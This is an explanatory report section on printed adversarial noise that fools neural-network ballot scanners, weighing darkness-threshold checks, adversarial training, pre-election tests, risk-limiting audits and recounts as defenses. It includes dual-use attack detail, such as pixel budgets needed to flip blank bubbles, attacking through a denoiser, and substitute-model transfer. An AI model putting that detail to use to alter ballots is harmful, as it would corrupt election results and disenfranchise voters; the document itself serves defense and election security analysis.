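The table describes digital images, and printing makes bubbles darker. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* reports a typical difference of 0.062 per pixel between the computed l∞ pattern and the one recovered from the scan. If that difference were all extra darkness, an altered bubble could reach 12.5%. That assumption is extreme because some of the difference is random, but neither ballot study reports how dark its printed bubbles were. The researchers could measure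 this from their existing scans.

If the scanner used both of Dominion's thresholds, a reading of 12.5% would still not give the attacker a vote, because the contest would go to officials. The darkness rule would classify the bubble as marked, as the network does, only if the reading reached the upper threshold of 35%. That would take a change of about 90/255 at every pixel, far more than the 32/255 that Mahmood and colleagues found easy to see.

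A single low threshold leaves much less room. At the 7% default that VotingWorks recommends, a change of 18/255 at every pixel would be enough, and 16/255 might be if the clean bubble already scored close to 1%. (This assumes that the scanner averages gray values. VotingWorks converts the image to black and white first, which would probably turn such a light gray white.)

Some states set the thresholds by rule. Georgia's rule, as published by Justia, requires scanners to count a bubble as a vote if at least 20% of it is filled and to ignore it if less than 10% is filled. Anything in between goes to a review panel. The Georgia State Election Board's *Definition of Vote* (2026) contains the same limits for ignoring and reviewing a mark. A scanner that counted a bubble darkened by 6.3% would appear to break this rule, so a manufacturer might need a darkness check in Georgia anyway.

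In 2020, the Brennan Center, a policy institute, urged Georgia to start reviewing marks at 5% and count them automatically only from 25%, so that scanners would reject fewer legitimate votes without review. With a 5% limit, the darkness rule alone could flag some altered bubbles.

### What the check would cost

Barretto and colleagues built a very similar hybrid, but to improve accuracy rather than to resist attacks. It sends a bubble to adjudication if either the network's or the threshold program's result is uncertain, or if the two results differ. They also built a hybrid to save labor, which uses the threshold program only when the network's result is uncertain. The table compares the two hybrids on the 68,612 Humboldt test bubbles, again counting every adjudicated bubble as correct.

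| System | Errors | Accuracy | Sent to adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 72 | 99.895% | 3.179% |
| Network alone | 24 | 99.965% | 2.135% |
| Hybrid that flags disagreement | 15 | 99.978% | 4.725% |
| Labor-saving hybrid | 55 | 99.920% | 0.627% |

The hybrid that flags disagreement sent 1,777 more bubbles to officials than the network alone did, and avoided nine errors. About 200 extra reviews for each error avoided is a lot of work for a small gain if nobody is attacking the election.

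Nearly all the extra work came from 1,742 bubbles that the threshold program marked as ambiguous and the network read correctly. A narrower check could ignore these and flag only direct contradictions, in which one program reads a vote and the other reads a blank. The test produced 26 such contradictions, or 0.04% of the bubbles, and the network was right every time.

The narrower check would be easier to evade because the attacker would have to reach only 12% instead of 35%. In five of their 24 answers, members of the 2026 expert panel accepted l∞ noise of 32/255, which could barely reach 12%. All five answers were for ResNet-20 or VGG-16. In the 2025 tests, printed noise of that strength flipped at most two of 500 bubbles on either model.

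Either check would also remove some of the benefit of using a network. If the network recognizes a faint mark that the threshold would miss, an official has to look at it before it counts, so the network no longer saves that labor. The vote is still counted if the official reads the mark correctly.

An attack would sharply increase the workload. In the earlier example with 1,690 altered ballots, about 960 would go to officials if the noise always worked, and all of them would have a bubble that looked empty beside the same candidate's name. Officials would probably notice the pattern. An attacker who altered all 34,000 ballots would create more than 19,000 reviews, which could delay the result even though the false votes didn't count.

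The labor-saving hybrid would offer little protection, because noise that made the network confident would bypass the darkness rule. Barretto and colleagues suggest that the network alone might be as accurate as the other hybrid if it sent more of its uncertain cases to officials. That may be true of ordinary marks, but an attack that maximizes the loss can keep raising the network's confidence in the wrong label after the label has flipped.

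### Training a network to resist noise

Adversarial training tries to fix the network itself. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current version of the network and then adjusts its weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier, where δ is the noise. The developer approximates it with an attack such as PGD. For ballots, the training set would include blank bubbles with adversarial noise, all labeled "blank".

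The method has improved robustness on photographs but has not solved the problem. A 2023 defense that Mahmood and colleagues cite as one of the best recent ones had a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories. The usual l∞ budget for that collection is 8/255, half the main budget in the ballot studies. In 2025, Redgrave and Czajka proposed a form of adversarial training meant to improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so newer methods may do better than the 2023 figure suggests.

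Neither ballot study tested adversarial training, and apparently no one has published a test of it on ballot marks. Bubbles are much simpler than photographs and have only two labels, so adversarial training might work better on them. A developer would have to train against several kinds of noise and check that the network still reads faint votes correctly.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no noise within a stated budget can change a particular label. This is easy to calculate for a linear model. In the earlier worked example, an l1 budget of 20 could not raise the blank bubble's score from −1 to zero, so the bubble is certified against l1 noise of that size. An l2 budget of 2, spread over the 1,000 pixels where darkening helps the attacker, can add 2 × 0.02 × √1,000 ≈ 1.26 to the score. That is enough to raise it above zero, so the bubble is not certified against l2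 noise of that size.

Neural networks are harder to certify. One method calculates, layer by layer, a conservative limit on how much an adversarial change can affect the output. Another, randomized smoothing, adds different random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a small adversarial change cannot alter the result, although this guarantee usually holds only with a stated probability. As with adversarial training, there appears to be no published test on ballot marks.

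A darkness threshold is a simple certified classifier because the limits in the table above hold for every noise pattern within the budget. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, so developers who use it can only report which attacks have failed so far.

Bubbles should be well suited to certification. Filling 1,000 white pixels with black ink changes the image by an l2 distance of √1,000, or about 32, which is 16 times the attacker's budget. Even a thin check mark covering 100 pixels changes it by 10. In principle, a classifier could ignore all noise within the budget and still read such marks. These goals conflict for very faint marks, which can be as close to blank paper as the noise is.

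### How much robustness an election needs

According to Mahmood and colleagues, researchers often regard a defense with 70% robust accuracy as successful. Even 90% may be too low for elections. In their example, a 10% flip rate moved the margin by about 2.5 points.

If the 90% came from a test on equal numbers of blank and filled bubbles, the flip rate could be as high as 20%, which would move the margin by about 5 points. Under the same assumptions, the flip rate would have to be below 2% to keep the shift below half a point, or below 0.9% if every false overvote cancelled a vote.

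Federal certification is much stricter about ordinary errors. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0 Test Assertions* requires each tabulating device to read at least 1,670,000 ballot positions without a mistake and forbids systems from reading imperfections in the ballot paper as valid marks. But a network that adversarial noise could fool might still pass if the test ballots contained no such noise.

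Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. The denoiser in the printed tests should not yet count as a defense because neither ballot study used attacks designed to get past it. An attacker who knew the denoiser's weights could treat it and the classifier as one network and calculate the gradient through both.

Mahmood and colleagues had already overcome a similar obstacle with Twins, a model that enlarges each bubble image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. They first computed noise for the enlarged image, but shrinking it for printing removed most of the noise. They then treated the enlargement as part of the model and attacked the small image directly, which made Twins one of the easiest models to fool in the digital tests. A denoiser might be harder to overcome, especially after printing, but nobody has tried the equivalent attack on a bubble classifier with a denoiser.

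### Recommendations from the 2025 study

Mahmood and colleagues recommend that manufacturers disclose how their systems interpret marks and that voter-intent rules become formal enough to support standard labeled datasets. They also recommend that developers build models closer to human perception and that researchers explore ways to alert voters privately about marginal marks. They do not propose a particular defense.

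Standard labels would be hard to agree on because the rules differ between states. A scanner in Georgia does not count a light mark that fills 8% of a bubble as a vote, but a Minnesota official who could tell what the voter meant would have to count it. The same image would need different labels in the two states. People also disagree about how to describe a mark. Barretto and colleagues first labeled marks as light, partial or proper, but merged the three categories after finding that the distinction depended on who was labeling.

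A model that classified bubbles exactly as people do would be unaffected by noise that people can't see. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain how to build one, and high accuracy on ordinary marks does not show that a model does this. A person judging a mark can also look at the rest of the contest, whereas the models in both ballot studies classified each bubble on its own.

Private alerts would be most useful when a voter has skipped a contest. If the scanner asked whether they meant to mark Adams, they could reject the false vote. NIST's paper on an earlier draft of the guidelines similarly says that polling-place scanners should return ballots with marginal marks. But the scanner has to recognize that the mark is doubtful, and a network that misreads the noise with high confidence would not trigger an alert. The darkness check could trigger it instead. Private alerts would not help people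 who vote by mail.

Unlike the other recommendations, disclosure could also help an attacker. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission already requires manufacturers to document which marks are valid, ambiguous and invalid, and any settings that affect detection. VotingWorks makes this documentation public. For a trained network, a manufacturer could meet much of the need for disclosure with sample images and test results, without publishing the weights that a white-box attack requires.

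Keeping the model's weights secret would make the attack harder, but relying on secrecy would be risky because every scanner would contain a copy of the model, possibly for many years. An attacker might also train a substitute model on public ballot images and compute the noise on that, since noise computed for one model sometimes fools another. Standard labeled datasets would make the substitute easier to train, although neither ballot study measured how well noise transfers between models. Secrecy would also keep the weights from independent researchers, unless the manufacturer gave them access.

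A darkness check involves less of a trade-off, because an attacker who learns that the threshold is 12% still has to put enough ink on the paper to reach it.

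## Election tests, audits and recounts that could reveal the attack

Only a manufacturer can add a darkness check to a scanner, but election officials already test their equipment before voting, monitor it on election day and check the results afterwards. Any of these steps could reveal altered ballots. Neither ballot study tried the attack on a voting system in use, so the figures below are calculated rather than measured.

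Most of them use the earlier race with 34,000 voters, in which 45% choose Baker, 43% choose Adams and 12% skip the contest. The attacker has altered 5% of the ballots, or 1,700, and the noise always works. If every false overvote cancels a vote, the scanners report that Adams won by 289 votes, although Baker really won by 680.

### Testing before the election

In a logic and accuracy test, officials scan ballots with known marks and compare the totals with the expected ones. Every state requires such a test before each election, but *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2022), a review of all fifty states, finds that the tests vary widely in scope and rigor.

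The test can reveal the attack only if it uses ballots from the real print run, because only those carry the noise.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Management Guidelines* advise officials to include ballots with no selections in their tests and to test every ballot style as soon as the printed ballots arrive, before any voter receives one. The commission's *Ballot Building* also recommends testing with preprinted ballots once printing is finished, to make sure scanners count them accurately.

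Some offices get a small, separate set of test ballots from their printer, and a compromised printer could leave the noise off those. The Election Assistance Commission's *Quick Start Management Guide for Ballot Preparation/Printing and Pre-Election Testing*, an older document, tells officials to add blank ballots to a deck supplied by a vendor. It also recommends taking ballots from the top, middle and bottom of the test stack, but only to check that the ink is even. None of these guides says how many blank ballots to scan, or asks officials to pick them at random from the whole delivery.

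State and local instructions leave a similar gap. The Pennsylvania Department of State tells counties to include a blank ballot and to print test ballots on the same stock as the real ones, but the test ballots can still come from a different print run. Boulder County (2026), in Colorado, says its test is meant to confirm that the equipment counts every position "where a properly marked selection is made". That purpose does not cover the opposite error, in which the equipment counts an empty bubble as a vote.

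The number of blank ballots matters a great deal. Let *f* be the share of altered ballots multiplied by the flip rate. The chance that *n* randomly chosen blank ballots include at least one that the scanner misreads is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Ballots altered | Flip rate | Chance that 60 blank ballots reveal the attack | Blank ballots needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 598 |
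| 100% | 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

The attack in the middle row is hard to find, but it is also weak. Even if every overvote cancelled a vote, the attack would reduce Baker's lead by only about 97 votes, though that could still decide a very close race. The attacker can't make the attack stronger without making it easier to find, because the share of ballots that flip determines both how far the result moves and how easily a test finds the noise.

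These odds depend on choosing ballots at random. Printers often deliver ballots in shrink-wrapped packs, and the Election Assistance Commission recommends packs of 100 or fewer and warns officials not to assume that all the packs are correct because one is. If the 1,700 altered ballots filled 17 of 340 packs, scanning 60 ballots from a single pack would have only a 5% chance of finding the noise, while scanning one ballot from each of 60 packs would have about a 97% chance. The scanned ballots must also include the targeted contest, which may appear in only part of a county.

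If the test finds a false vote, officials still have to work out what caused it. Under a rule published by the Iowa Legislature (2025), the scanner's report must match the test plan, including undervotes and overvotes, or the county may not use the equipment. Elsewhere, officials may blame the scanner. The Election Assistance Commission's *Logic & Accuracy Testing* suggests replacing a machine that makes an unexplained error or flagging it for investigation. A replacement with the same classifier would probably misread the same ballot, which would suggest that the problem was on the paper. But if the noise fooled the classifier only some of the time, a second scan might read the ballot correctly, and officials might mistake the first error for a glitch.

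Printed noise is in one way easier to catch by testing than malicious software is. The noise is on the paper, so it has the same effect during a test as during the election, while a hacked scanner could behave correctly until election day.

### Warnings on election day

In the example, about 765 altered ballots go to people who vote for Baker (34,000 × 5% × 45%). If everyone votes in person and the overvote warning is on, all of them, or about one voter in 44, will see a false warning. Each of 20 equally busy polling places, open for 13 hours, would have about 38 false warnings, or roughly three an hour.

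Whether anyone would find the extra warnings strange depends on how many are normal. Official overvote statistics are an imperfect guide because they leave out overvotes that voters corrected on a new ballot after a warning. Florida's reports also cover only the top race. If, for example, one voter in 500 normally overvoted a legislative contest by mistake, the district would have 68 warnings, and the attack would add more than ten times as many.

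An attacker who altered every ballot with noise that worked 10% of the time would cause twice as many false warnings, about 1,530. A low flip rate therefore doesn't reduce false warnings on election day if the attacker compensates by altering more ballots.

Unlike warnings caused by ordinary mistakes, these would all concern the same contest, and each ballot would have only one visible mark in that contest. But each poll worker would see only a few of them, and ballot secrecy may stop poll workers from looking closely. Finding the pattern would require comparing reports from several polling places or examining the ballots that voters returned as spoiled. If officials keep those ballots, they are some of the best physical evidence of the attack.

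### What an audit of the paper would find

A post-election audit compares the paper ballots with the machine results. The table shows what auditors would find on the 1,700 altered ballots if every voter who got a warning cast the ballot anyway.

| Voter's choice | Altered ballots | Machine record | What a person sees | Error in Adams's favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 731 | Adams | Adams | None |
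| Baker | 765 | Overvote | Baker | One vote |
| Nobody | 204 | Adams | Blank | One vote |

The machine record is wrong on 969 ballots, or 2.85% of the total. A full hand count would correct all of them and restore Baker's 680-vote lead.

A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample of ballots, then expands to a full hand count if the evidence for the reported winner is too weak. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* defines the risk limit as the maximum probability that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a limit of 5%, an audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Jones, Park and colleagues report in *Scan, Shuffle, Rescan* that US jurisdictions use limits between 1% and 10%.

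In a ballot-polling audit, people read randomly chosen ballots without looking at how the machine read each one. Lindeman, Stark and Yates developed a common method, BRAVO, in 2011. In the simplest form of BRAVO, auditors keep a score that starts at 1. A sampled vote for the reported winner multiplies the score by twice that candidate's reported share of the two-candidate vote, and a vote for the loser multiplies it by twice the loser's reported share. A ballot with no vote in the contest leaves the score unchanged. With a 5% risk limit, the auditors confirm the result if the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

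Adams's reported share is about 50.49%, so each Adams vote multiplies the score by 1.0098 and each Baker vote multiplies it by 0.9902. The score can reach 20 only if the sample contains at least 306 more votes for Adams than for Baker. Because Baker actually has more votes, the score tends to fall, and the audit would almost certainly end in a full hand count. But Adams leads by only 289 votes even in the false machine result, so the audit would probably end in a full hand count whoever had won, and the need for one would not be a sign of an attack.

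A ballot-comparison audit checks each sampled ballot against its own cast vote record. It requires a record for every ballot and a way to match the two, but it gets much more information from each ballot than ballot polling does. For a contest with 10,000 ballots, a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, Jones and colleagues estimate that a ballot-comparison audit would need about 600 ballots, while ballot polling would require a full hand count. The sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the margin, so Adams's 0.85% lead would require about 700.

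In a sample of 700 ballots, the auditors would expect about 20 errors, all in Adams's favor. Adams's reported lead would be only six votes in a sample that size, so the paper ballots would show Baker about 14 votes ahead. The auditors could not confirm the result and would expand the audit.

In the third method, batch comparison, auditors recount whole batches of ballots by hand. In a typical batch of 500 with 25 altered ballots, the hand count would give Adams about three fewer votes and Baker about 11 more than the machine count. This would show the direction of the error but not which ballots caused it.

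### Finding the cause

Mahmood and colleagues point out that risk-limiting audits detect only whether the reported outcome is wrong, and that finding the cause can be complicated or impossible. How much an audit helps investigators find the cause depends on the method. A ballot-polling audit shows that the sample doesn't support the reported winner, which would also happen if someone had changed the totals in a database. A comparison audit gives investigators the individual ballots that the machine misread.

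Those ballots would provide strong clues because each would have an apparently empty bubble beside Adams's name that the scanner had read as marked. Investigators could scan the same ballots on equipment with a different classifier, and scan clean ballots from another printer on the original equipment. If the errors came from the paper rather than the machine, they could examine the bubbles under a magnifier and compare them with the approved print file.

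Fuller, Pai and Russell proposed in 2024 that scanners record marginal marks as marginal, so that audits can account for the ambiguity. Like private alerts to voters, this would help against adversarial noise only if the classifier had low confidence in its reading of the altered bubbles.

### Machines, images and paper

Some audits recount ballots by machine. In the Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey* (2026), 68.4% of states reported requiring a manual tabulation audit and 16% reported requiring a machine audit. If the second count uses the same classifier, it will probably repeat the error, and the matching counts will make the false result look more reliable.

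Recounting with a program that measures average darkness has a better chance of revealing the attack than recounting with another neural network, which might repeat the error. The darkness program would probably get a different result from the first count on hundreds of ballots.

A person who looks at the ballot images should see the same empty bubbles as on the paper, but the images can also be altered, as the UnclearBallot experiment showed. Inspecting the original paper ballots by hand is the strongest check because it works against both adversarial perturbations and altered images.

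Jones and colleagues propose an audit that relies mainly on machines and is designed to work even if the scanners are malicious. Officials scan all the ballots, print an encrypted label on each one, shuffle them and scan them again. Software uses the labels to match the two records of each ballot. If the scanners were programmed to misread every hundredth ballot, for example, the shuffle would put different ballots in those positions and the two records would differ.

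In the basic version, any disagreement leads to a full hand count. If there is none, people inspect *h* randomly chosen ballots, where

h = log(α) / log(1 − α^(2/M) / 2), rounded up

Here α is the risk limit and M is the reported margin in votes. With a 5% risk limit and a margin of at least 100 votes, five ballots are enough, which is far less work than an ordinary audit of a close race. For the 10,000-ballot contest, Jones and colleagues estimate that a more elaborate version of their audit would take less than 8 hours, compared with almost 15 hours for a ballot-comparison audit.

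Altered ballots break one of the assumptions behind this guarantee, which is that a scanner can't tell apart ballots cast for the same candidate. The noise makes some of Baker's ballots different from the rest, and they stay different after the shuffle. If the noise always works, both scans make the same errors on the same ballots, and the software finds no disagreement. Only the hand inspection remains, and five ballots have about a 13% chance of including one of the 969 errors. In the example, the audit would therefore accept the wrong winner about 87% of the time, although its risk limit is 5%. (This is a rough application, since the basic version does not treat blank contests as a separate category.)

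Noise that works only some of the time would be much easier to catch. If the attacker altered every ballot and each altered bubble had an independent 10% chance of flipping in each scan, about 3,500 ballots would produce different records in the two scans. The more elaborate version also mixes in test ballots with known votes, which could reveal the noise if they came from the altered print run, but not if they were printed separately.

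Jones and colleagues do not recommend relying on their method in the near term, because modern scanners can probably tell individual ballots apart by their paper fibers or the voter's marks. Printed noise is another reason for caution.

### Which contests states audit

An audit protects only the contests it covers. The United States has no national auditing standard, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025). MIT Election Lab reports that 36 states required traditional audits as of August 2026 and seven required risk-limiting audits. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists the seven as Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. Connecticut is running a pilot in 2026 and will require risk-limiting audits from 2027.

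Other counts differ slightly. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, counted six states in 2026. In the Election Assistance Commission's 2024 survey, 24% of states reported a requirement, which is probably about nine states, since the survey equates seven states with 18%. The Movement Advancement Project also gives a total of 16, but this includes states where the audits are optional or still being piloted.

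States that require risk-limiting audits may audit only some races. Maryland's 2025 law requires an audit of at least one statewide contest, according to an analysis by the Maryland General Assembly. The state board can add other contests, and local boards can audit local ones. Georgia usually audits one contest. For its May 2026 primary, it audited two, the Republican race for US Senate and the Democratic race for governor, according to Governing. In Colorado, every county takes part, but the secretary of state's procedures determine which races they audit, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*.

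Connecticut may audit state and municipal elections differently. A bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes risk-limiting audits for state elections and separate rules for regular audits of municipal elections.

State legislative and local races are the most likely targets, and an audit of the governor's race could correctly confirm its winner even if a legislative race on the same ballots was called for the wrong candidate. Auditors could check every race on the ballots they sampled, but a statewide sample contains few ballots from any one district. If they sampled 1,000 of 3 million ballots, they would expect only 11 from the 34,000-voter district and would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one error in its legislative race.

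A traditional audit usually checks a fixed share of precincts or machines, whatever the margin. Suppose the district has 40 equal precincts, the altered ballots all went to ten of them, and officials hand-count the legislative race in two precincts chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one affected precinct is about 44%. In an affected precinct, the hand count would find about 77 more votes for Baker and 20 fewer for Adams among 850 ballots, a difference too large to dismiss as a few stray marks. New Mexico and Oregon improve the odds by auditing more ballots when the margin is small.

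States differ in how they handle a discrepancy found in an audit. In Massachusetts, the secretary of state can order more audits if the first one raises doubts about the count. County boards in Kentucky can open an investigation and expand it until they find the reason for the discrepancy. Georgia law does not set out a procedure for dealing with one, according to MIT Election Lab.

### Recounts

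Recounts can reach contests that audits miss. Ballotpedia's *Nine states have changed their recount laws in 2025* reports that 28 states have automatic recounts, most often triggered by a narrow margin. Candidates can request a recount in 42 states. Mississippi and Tennessee do not allow recounts. The close races in Virginia and New Hampshire described earlier show that recounts happen in state legislative contests.

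Arizona, for example, requires a recount if the margin is at most 0.5% of the votes cast, so Adams's reported lead of 0.85% would not trigger one there. Baker might still be able to request a recount, but 21 states allow requests only if the margin is small enough.

To reveal the attack, a recount has to involve people reading the ballots. Jones and colleagues cite a report on audits and recounts which found that many recounts consist of scanning the ballots again. Rescanning them with the same classifier could reproduce the false result. A procedure that mixes scanning and hand counting, like Virginia's, could still leave the false votes for Adams in the total.

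### Votes that the paper can't restore

A full hand count recovers the vote of anyone who marked an altered ballot for Baker and cast it, whether or not they received a warning. If a voter exchanged the altered ballot and cast a valid replacement, the original count already included their vote.

Other voters may be harder to help. Someone who returned the ballot and left without completing another has no ballot in the count. Someone who got a second false warning might leave the contest blank on the next ballot, or vote for Adams, and a hand counter would have to accept that ballot as marked. A spoiled ballot may preserve the original choice, but officials can't simply add it to the total, because the same voter may have cast a replacement.

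If 5% of the 765 Baker voters who got a false warning left without voting, Baker would lose about 38 votes that no audit or recount could restore. Baker's true lead is 680 votes, so Baker would still win. If the true lead were only 30 votes, Baker would lose even in a perfectly accurate hand count.
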